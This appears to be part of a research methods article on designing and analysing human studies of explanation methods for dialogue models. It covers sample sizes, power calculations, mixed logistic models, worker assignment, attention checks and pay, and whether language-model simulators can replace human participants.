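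No one seems to have tested whether methods with higher response-picking scores lead to better decisions. A bank could do so by having staff check a chatbot's draft replies before sending them, giving each group of staff highlights from a different method. The bank would mainly measure how often each group stopped a wrong reply, such as "We have blocked your card" to someone asking about opening hours. Including a group with no highlights would show whether any of the methods helped, and timing each reply would show whether the help was worth the time it took. Researchers could also run the same methods through a response-picking study to see whether both studies rank the methods in the same order.

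## How many answers are needed, and how should they be analysed?

With 600 answers per attribution method, a study can reliably detect a gap of about 8 percentage points between two methods. The best two methods in the 2021 dialogue study were only 2.38 points apart, so that study was too small to show which was better.

### What 600 answers can show

If researchers repeated a study with new messages and new workers, every score would change a little by luck. The standard error is the typical size of that change:

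standard error = √[ p(1 − p) / n ]

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of answers. LERG_S scored 56.03% on 600 answers, so its standard error is about 2 percentage points. The gap between two methods is affected by chance variation in both scores, so its standard error is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. Two equally good methods would produce a gap that large 5% of the time.

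The table applies this to the 2021 results, treating all answers as independent.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LERG_S and random highlights | 19.88 | 2.82 | 7.0 | 14.4 to 25.4 |
| Gradient and random highlights | 6.37 | 2.81 | 2.3 | 0.9 to 11.9 |
| LERG_S and Shapley-w | 2.38 | 2.87 | 0.8 | −3.2 to 8.0 |
| LERG_L and LIME | 1.60 | 2.88 | 0.6 | −4.0 to 7.2 |

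Chance can't explain LERG_S's lead over random highlights, but it could easily explain the lead over Shapley-w, since two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 41% of the time. Tuan and colleagues call that lead significant, but the significance tests they describe were on perplexity.

How large would the study have had to be? Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, explain the idea of power, which is the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for at least 80%. For two methods with true scores p₁ and p₂, the number of independent answers needed per method is

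n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. If the true scores are 56.03% and 53.65%, n is about 6,900, more than 11 times what the study had. At three cents an answer, collecting that many for each of the two methods would cost about $410.

With 600 answers per method, the power to detect this gap is only about 13%. A significant result would also overstate the gap, because the measured gap would have to be at least 5.6 points, more than twice the true size, to reach significance. Card and colleagues warn that small studies exaggerate effects in this way whenever researchers publish only their significant results.

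### Three answers to the same message

The 600 answers weren't independent, because they came from 200 messages with three answers each. If one person finds a message easy, the next person probably will too. The correlation between two answers to the same message, r, shows how much this matters. With three answers per message, the squared standard error of a score grows by a factor called the design effect:

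design effect = 1 + 2r

Suppose half of the messages are easy, with 86% of answers right, and half are hard, with 26% right. The average is 56%, and r is 0.37. The design effect is 1.73, so 600 answers give only as much information as about 350 independent ones.

But using the same messages for every method, as Tuan and colleagues did, can reduce the number of answers needed. If a message is equally easy or hard with both methods' highlights, its difficulty cancels out when researchers compare the methods. The table shows both extremes for r = 0.37.

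| Assumption | Standard error of the gap between LERG_S and Shapley-w | Answers needed per method |
|---|---|---|
| All answers are independent | 2.87 | 6,900 |
| A message's difficulty with one method says nothing about its difficulty with the other | 3.78 | 11,900 |
| A message is equally difficult with both methods | 2.29 | 4,400 |

The truth is probably between the last two rows. Even in the best case, the gap is only about one standard error. The gap would be significant only if r were above 0.8, meaning people would nearly always succeed or fail together on a message. That seems unlikely when they see only a few words.

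A paired test takes advantage of the shared messages. Card and colleagues describe McNemar's test, which looks only at items where one method succeeds and the other fails:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of messages that people got right only with the first method, and c is the number they got right only with the second. The difference is significant if χ² is above 3.84. Suppose a study has 1,000 messages, with one answer per message for each method, and the first method leads by 24 messages. If b is 212 and c is 188, χ² is 1.44 and the lead could be luck. The same lead is significant if b is 62 and c is 38, because χ² is then 5.76.

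This test needs the result for each message, so it can't be run on the published 2021 table, which gives only one average per method.

Researchers can also save money by collecting one set of answers for both methods when the two highlight exactly the same words, since people would see the same question either way. They can then spend the rest of the budget on messages where the highlights differ.

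### A model for messages and workers

Workers differ too. If a very careful worker happens to answer many of the LERG_S questions, LERG_S will look better than it is. A mixed logistic model can account for messages and workers together:

log[ P / (1 − P) ] = β_method + u_message + v_worker

P is the probability that a particular worker gets a particular message right with a particular method. The left-hand side is the log odds, which is 0 when P is 50%. The three terms on the right are:

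- β_method, the effect of the method. It is a fixed effect because researchers want to compare these particular methods.
- u_message, how much easier or harder this message is than average.
- v_worker, how much better or worse this worker is than average.

The last two are random effects. The model treats them as draws from bell curves centred on zero, because researchers want conclusions that also hold for other messages and people.

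If we ignore the random effects, the 2021 scores give β values of 0.24 for LERG_S, 0.15 for Shapley-w and −0.57 for random highlights. For a hard message with u = −1, an average worker would have a 32% chance of answering correctly with LERG_S and a 17% chance with random highlights. A worker with v = 0.5 would have a 44% chance with LERG_S on the same message.

This version assumes that a hard message is equally hard with every method. That is doubtful, since a method might highlight "roses" in one message and miss the most useful word in the next. Researchers can allow for this by adding random slopes, which are extra terms for each combination of message and method and for each combination of worker and method. *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020) reports that slopes for annotators brought no benefit on a task about whether one sentence implies another. For response picking,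 the slopes for messages are probably more important to keep.

In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) show what can happen without such a model by simulating ratings of summaries from equally good systems. A test at the 5% level should have found a difference in 5% of trials, but when three people did all the rating, ordinary tests found a difference in about 40%. Tuan and colleagues don't say how many workers took part altogether, so it is hard to judge how serious this problem was in their 2021 study.

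Yin and Neubig used a mixed model with random effects for people and for word pairs. The model was linear, which is less suitable for right-or-wrong answers than a logistic one. They needed a model of this kind because each person judged 40 sentences in a row with one word pair and one kind of explanation, so the roughly 800 answers for each kind of explanation came from only about 20 blocks. For blocks of m answers, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between answers in the same block. A correlation of just 0.05 would make those 800 answers about as informative as 270 independent ones.

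No simple formula gives the power of a study with all these effects, so Card and colleagues recommend simulation. Researchers assume a size for the gap and for the variation among messages and among workers, generate thousands of artificial datasets, and analyse each one as they plan to analyse the real one. The power is the share of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction. A small pilot study can supply realistic values for the variation.

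### More messages or more answers per message?

Steen and Markert found that, for a fixed budget, one judgement per item gave more statistical power for comparing systems than several. A second answer to the same message partly repeats the first, so it adds less information than an answer to a new message. By this reasoning, 600 messages with one answer per method would have been better than 200 with three, at the same price.

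*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) advises dataset builders to consider collecting more answers per item, which seems to conflict with Steen and Markert's advice. For accuracy, the best number of answers per item in its simulations ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the dataset. But the answer key was itself a vote among raters, so extra raters made the key more reliable. In a response-picking study, the right reply is known in advance, so Steen and Markert's advice fits better.

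Some repeated answers are still useful for measuring agreement. Researchers could collect three answers for 50 of the messages and one for the rest.

### Single answers or majority votes

Tuan and colleagues report a percentage of answers, while Lu and colleagues took a vote among five people for each question. These scores aren't comparable. If every message is equally difficult, the probability that at least two of three people are right is

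p²(3 − 2p)

This turns LERG_S's 56% into 59% and the 36% for random highlights into 30%. The gap grows from 20 points to 29, although the answers are the same. The evidence doesn't get stronger, because there are now 200 votes instead of 600 answers, and the gap falls from about 7 standard errors to about 6.

Votes also need a rule for ties. When three people guess blindly among four replies, they tie 37.5% of the time by each picking a different one. The vote is then right by chance 16% of the time if ties count as wrong, or 25% if they are left out. Lu and colleagues counted ties as wrong. On their news questions, two right answers out of five could win the vote if the other three all differed, so a "success" could mean that anywhere from 40% to 100% of people were right.

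Single answers are the better main score because they keep this information and fit directly into the mixed model. If people can answer "don't know", researchers could score that answer as a blind guess, which is worth 0.25 with four replies, so that people neither gain nor lose by admitting that they are guessing. Someone with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 "don't knows" would then score 67.5%.

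### Giving questions to workers

Each worker should see every kind of highlight but never the same message twice. Suppose a study has 210 messages and seven kinds of highlights. Researchers split the messages into seven sets of 30 and the workers into seven groups. Group 1 sees the first set with LERG_S highlights, the second with Shapley-w highlights and so on, and the pairing shifts by one set for each later group. If each worker answers five questions from every set, in random order, 126 workers would provide three answers for each message with each kind of highlight. Differences between workers would then affect all seven kinds about equally. This is harder to ensure when a separate group judges each kind, as may have happened in the LimitedInk study.

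Mixing shared and randomly chosen problems is another arrangement that works well when each person can answer only a few questions. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), each participant judged eight problems, four that were the same for everyone and four drawn at random from a larger set. The shared problems make it easier to compare groups, and the random ones make the results depend less on a few hand-picked examples.

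Practice questions help people understand the task before their answers count. Tuan and colleagues' instructions gave one worked example, the easy question about roses. Practice should also include some hard questions, so that people don't assume they have misunderstood when they see "wait __ what __ of __". Hong and Roth gave their volunteers guidelines with examples and let them ask questions at any time, though that kind of support is difficult to provide to hundreds of online workers.

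Feedback should stop when the practice ends. A sample screen from Yin and Neubig's study shows "Correct!" under an answer, so participants apparently learned whether they were right as they went along. Over 40 similar sentences, they could have improved by learning the model's habits instead of by using the explanations.

### Careless answers, time and pay

Blind guesses pull every score towards 25% and shrink the gaps between methods. If 20% of answers are blind guesses, a true gap of 10 points becomes 8, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many answers.

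An attention check can catch some of this. It should show a whole message with one obvious reply, because even careful people can fail a masked question. Someone guessing at random has a 25% chance of passing one such check but less than a 2% chance of passing three. Workers who paste questions into a chatbot would pass, so detecting them requires a different check.

Researchers should never exclude people for scoring badly on the real questions. With poor highlights, honest people will score close to the guessing rate, and removing them would make the worst methods look better. Researchers should fix the exclusion rules before anyone sees the results, for example by preregistering the study (recording the plan in advance), as Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) did for an experiment with 128 people in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*.

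Lu and colleagues removed workers who finished 100 questions in under two minutes or who answered "I don't know" to all of them. The minimum time was lenient, since it allowed workers to spend only 1.2 seconds on each question. The average worker took about 18 minutes, or 11 seconds a question. Tuan and colleagues assumed only six seconds a question, even though their workers also had to read four replies.

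Paying a fixed amount per question rewards speed. At three cents a question, someone who answers each one in three seconds earns $36 an hour, twice what Tuan and colleagues intended. Steen and Markert timed a pilot and set their pay so that workers would earn at least £7.50 an hour. Palod and colleagues paid $3 for about 20 minutes, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, a bonus that gives people a reason to think about hard questions. If a response-picking question takes 25 seconds, the 4,200 answers in the 2021 study would cost about $525 at $18 an hour, instead of $126 at three cents each.

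### Agreement and confidence

Low agreement between workers doesn't necessarily make a study unreliable. Steen and Markert's raters agreed only weakly about individual summaries, with values of 0.18 to 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But their disagreements mostly averaged out. When the researchers split the ratings into two halves with no people or documents in common, the systems' average scores correlated at 0.91 or more.

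Disagreement between participants in a response-picking study is partly a finding, because people who see only "what" and "of" have to guess, and they will guess differently. If researchers drop questions with low agreement, they remove the clearest failures of the worst methods. Reporting agreement for each method is more useful. Questions where most people chose the same wrong reply also deserve a close look, because their highlights were misleading and not just uninformative.

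Lu and colleagues checked their workers by having members of their own lab answer 100 questions from each dataset. The two groups agreed on whether people could recognise the label for 86% of film-review questions and 93% of news questions. They would have agreed on roughly 53% and 59% by chance, if the lab members were right about as often as the workers.

Confidence ratings are most informative when researchers compare them with individual answers. Suppose people give 600 answers and are right 56% of the time overall, but on only 26% of the 200 answers they call guesses and 71% of the other 400. The highlights would then be useful for about two-thirds of the questions, and people would know which ones. If they were right 56% of the time at every level of confidence, they couldn't tell when to trust the highlights.

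### What to report

Most studies leave out much of this information. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, checked 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts. None used a power analysis to choose the sample size. Only 9% reported statistical measures such as significance or confidence intervals, 29% gave information about pay, and 46% reported agreement. Such gaps make studies hard to repeat. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) cites an estimate that fewer than 5% of human evaluations are repeatable.

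A report on a response-picking study should state:

- the number of messages, workers and answers, how many questions each worker answered, and how the researchers chose these numbers
- the exact instructions, practice questions, candidate replies and answer key
- who took part, what they earned and how long they took
- the exclusion rules, and how many answers each method lost because of them
- how ties and "don't know" answers affect the score
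- the statistical model, with an interval for each score and for each gap that the researchers discuss
- where to find the anonymous data, with one row per answer giving the message, method, worker, chosen reply, confidence and time

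## Can language models answer in place of people?

A language model can take the participant's place in most tests of explanations, at a tiny fraction of the cost. On present evidence, this is useful for preparing a human study but is a poor substitute for one, because language models can often find the answer without using the explanation.

### How a simulator works

Researchers call the stand-in a simulator. It reads what a participant would read and predicts the output of the model being explained. In 2020, Treviso and Martins deliberately used simple models as laypeople, but recent simulators are general-purpose language models that can do many of the tasks themselves.

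Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used simulators to test concept-based explanations of text classifiers. These describe a classifier's internal calculations as a set of concepts, each represented by a few typical words or a short label. An experiment has up to three phases:

1. The simulator gets a description of the task and, in some versions, the concepts that matter most for each category.
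2. It sees example texts with the classifier's outputs. Some versions add the concepts behind each output.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts, with no explanations.

The score is the share of correct predictions in the last phase. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for about $7. Each version had 20 new texts, so the model made roughly 490,000 predictions. Human answers would have cost about $14,700 at the three cents each that Tuan and colleagues paid.

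The obvious problem is that the simulator can classify the texts itself. If a biography mentions teeth and the categories include "dentist", the simulator can predict the classifier's output without any information about the classifier. Poché and colleagues therefore also ran versions with anonymous category names, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". Explanations made no detectable difference to the scores with the real names, but clearly helped with the anonymous ones.

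Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 ranked the explanation methods in much the same order as GPT-4o-mini, and all three simulators put the same method first. Simulators could produce similar rankings without matching people's, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof people would rank the methods the same way.

### Good scores without any explanation

Poché returned to the method with other colleagues in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, published in September 2026. They first repeated the *ConSim* experiments with new classifiers and a different simulator, and the ranking of concept methods was broadly the same. They then added word attributions and written rationales as explanations, and compared four simulators with 8 to 15 billion parameters. The table shows how explanations changed the scores when the category names were visible. The concept explanations came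 in three versions with different amounts of detail.

| Simulator | Concepts | Word attributions | Written rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Better in all three versions | Better | No clear change |
| Gemma-4-12B | Better in two of three | No clear change | No clear change |
| Phi-4 | Better in all three versions | No clear change | No clear change |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worse in two of three | Worse | Worse |

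Even where concepts helped, they usually added only one to three percentage points. A simulator given the task description and category names, but no examples or explanations, already scored above 70% on several datasets.

That 70% is surprisingly high because the researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that always gave the true category would score only 50%. To reach 70%, the simulator had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7) without having seen any of the classifier's outputs. Perhaps some texts are ambiguous or have questionable labels, so different models give the same answer even though it counts as wrong.

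When the inputs were long film reviews, the simulators mostly chose labels themselves instead of predicting the classifier's output. Given only the task description, each simulator matched the true label more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time. Telling the simulators to reproduce the classifier's output even when they disagreed with it generally lowered the scores.

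The quality of the explanation also often made little difference. In one set of biographies, one method described "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as signs that somebody was not a dentist. Both methods scored 71.2% on that set.

The word-attribution result is the most relevant to highlights. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, LIME scored highest of ten attribution methods, beating each of the others by an average of 0.1 to 0.4 points. None of the 45 differences between pairs of methods was statistically significant, so the test doesn't help in choosing between them. In Lu and colleagues' study, people's scores on film reviews differed by 43 points between the best and worst methods. The tasks weren't the same, though, since those people saw only the highlights, while the simulator read each new text in full.

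### Anonymous names reward a different shortcut

Hiding the category names stops the simulator from simply classifying the text, but an explanation can reveal what the anonymous names stand for. To show this, the researchers invented a useless explanation method whose concepts are just the category names. It links "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon" without describing how the classifier recognises surgeons.

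With anonymous names, this method beat the best real concept method by 2.2 points and the no-explanation condition by 13.8. With the real names visible, it differed from the no-explanation condition by only 0.2 points. Replacing the word "surgeon" in the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a synonym or description would reveal the same information.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* makes five recommendations:

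- Include many texts that the classifier gets wrong.
- Include a baseline that leaks the label, and check that real explanations beat it.
- Use several simulators, prefer the more capable ones, and report each one's results.
- Repeat the experiment enough times for stable results, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose tasks that are new or hard enough that the simulator can't easily solve them from what it already knows.

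The results give the last point some support, since explanations helped most on a dataset with easily confused emotions such as anger and annoyance. The researchers also say their evidence doesn't show that simulators ignore explanations. An explanation might contain little information the simulator doesn't already have, so using it would change few answers. They didn't test larger models or models that reason before answering.

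Capable simulators have less to gain from explanations, which is a drawback of preferring them. In Hong and Roth's experiment on predicting answers to altered yes-or-no questions, the same explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 by about 31 points on average and that of GPT-4.1 by about 15. A researcher using GPT-3.5 would therefore have judged the explanations about twice as useful as a researcher using GPT-4.1.

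### How closely do simulators match people?

Hong and Roth also gave some of these questions to their 28 volunteers, whose accuracy rose by only 2 points. The gap is partly due to scoring. Simulators could decline to guess, which counted as wrong, while people always had to answer.

One test used questions that GPT-4 had rewritten, with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning as the explanation. Before seeing the explanation, GPT-3.5 attempted 57% of the questions and answered 48% of all the questions correctly. Afterwards, those figures rose to 91% and 81%. The share of all questions answered correctly therefore rose by 33 points, but accuracy on the questions it attempted rose by only 4 points, from 84% to 88%. Counting each refusal as a coin toss gives a gain of 16 points. On a smaller set of questions rewritten in the same way, people gained 1 point.

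GPT-3.5 gave the same answer as people 60% of the time before the explanation and 59% after it. Random guessing would match 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 did no better, agreeing with people 57% of the time in both phases, averaged over the seven types of question.

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison, had more encouraging results. It repeated a human study with seven language models. Participants saw one of two kinds of explanation, then judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether unfamiliar chemicals were safe. The original study ran nine statistical tests on how helpful people found the explanations, how accurately they predicted the AI's output and how confident they were. The two best models reproduced six of the nine results. The models matched the human results best on prediction and worst on confidence,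 and the larger of two Llama models did worse than the smaller one.

*ConSim* cites this study as evidence that simulators can approximate people. The evidence is weak because the study covers one experiment with two similar kinds of explanation, and the models may have seen the original results in training.

Language models stand in for people better when the task is mainly careful reading. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had people and GPT-4 Turbo check whether each point in an explanation appeared in a new input and in the model's output for it. For news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with three people had a kappa of 0.48 to 0.71, compared with 0.35 to 0.71 among the people. For medical advice, it was 0.54 to 0.74, compared with 0.73 to 0.76. The task didn't involve prediction, so these figures are weak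 evidence of how well models can replace people in picking responses.

A simulator doesn't have to match people's scores to rank methods correctly. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which compares 14 models with five human studies of explanations, relates the simulator's error in each condition to the difference between the human averages. Suppose people score 56% with one method's highlights and 54% with another's. A simulator that scores 20 points higher than people with both methods will still rank them correctly, but one that scores 20 points higher with the first and 23 with the second will reverse them. The top two methods in the dialogue study were about that close, so a small difference in the simulator's error between them could change which one ranks first.

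Research on topics other than explanations supports the same conclusion. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reviews evidence that models can recover the direction of some experimental effects but distort their size. Models' average answers can also resemble people's even when their answers don't vary the way people's do. These errors would be a problem for anyone using models to plan a sample size.

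### What this means for response picking

No one seems to have given the same response-picking questions to both people and language models, so the evidence is indirect. But a strong model could probably succeed in at least three ways that have little to do with the highlights.

A language model could choose from the candidate responses alone, as models did in *Artifacts or Abduction*. It could also rebuild the hidden words. People do this too with "__ roses cost __", but language models are trained to predict text and may manage it from much weaker clues, such as "__ lands __ night __ pick __". A model may also have memorized the conversation, since DailyDialog is a public dataset and its messages and replies could easily be in the training data.

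All three would help with random highlights as well as real ones. Suppose people score 56% with a method's highlights and 36% with random ones, while a simulator scores 93% and 90%. The gap is 20 points for people but only 3 for the simulator, so the simulator would make a useful method look almost worthless. A weak simulator might leave room for a larger gap, but there is no reason to expect its mistakes to resemble a person's.

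Another risk is that a simulator that is the same as the model being explained, or closely related to it, could predict that model's reply by generating its own. Using a simulator from another developer would reduce this risk.

Response picking should also have its own version of the baseline that leaks the label. One option is to highlight the words in the message that are closest in meaning to the right reply, without using the model being explained. If these words beat every attribution method, the score mainly measures how well the highlighted words hint at the answer.

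### When participants use a chatbot

Workers in a human study can also paste the questions into a chatbot and submit its answers. This couldn't have affected the 2021 dialogue study much, because capable chatbots weren't yet widely available. There seems to be no estimate of how common the practice is now in studies of explanations.

Chatbot answers would probably raise scores, whereas blind guessing lowers them. Suppose 30% of answers come from a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, whichever words it is shown. If people score 56% with a method's highlights and 36% with random ones, the measured scores would be 65% and 51%. The study would look more successful, even though the gap between the conditions would shrink from 20 points to 14.

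Ordinary attention checks won't catch workers who answer with a chatbot. A better check would use questions on which several chatbots choose the same wrong reply but people rarely choose it. Researchers could find these by testing the chatbots first and then a small group of people under supervision. If people choose the chatbots' reply 20% of the time, fewer than one in 10,000 honest workers would choose it on at least eight of ten such questions. These questions should not count towards any method's score.

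Preventing participants from using chatbots is harder. Blocking copy and paste does little against a chatbot that can read a screenshot, and recording when people leave the page would miss a second device. Some software can operate a website by itself. *UXAgent* (2025) describes language-model agents that browse a shopping site as simulated customers. Supervised sessions are probably the safest choice for a small study. In a large one, researchers could supervise some participants and check whether their results differ from everyone else's.

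### Using simulators before the human study

Simulators are most useful for finding faults in the questions. They can reveal candidates that give the answer away and distractors that are too good. If a model often picks a distractor when it is given the whole message, that distractor may itself be a good reply, though people should make the final decision.

Researchers can also use simulators to check whether the instructions are ambiguous. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that generates 50 simulated participants with different biographies and examines their reasoning for signs that they understood a question differently. In a response-picking study, this might reveal that some readers take "the best reply" to mean the most polite one, while others take it to mean the one the model gave.

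Five researchers who tried the system in *UXAgent* said that its data was "not like real humans" but still very helpful for improving a study. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) simulated twelve studies of where people first click on a page, and found misleading clicks backed by misleading reasons. A plausible reason from a simulator is therefore not evidence of how people think, though it is worth following up with a person.

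Before relying on a simulator for anything more, researchers should give it and a group of people the same questions, with at least two attribution methods and random highlights. They should mainly check whether the gaps between conditions match. A simulator that reproduces a large gap, such as the 20 points between LERG_S and random highlights, may help to screen out very poor methods. Researchers would need a much larger human comparison before trusting it with a gap of two points, and they might as well use those human answers instead.
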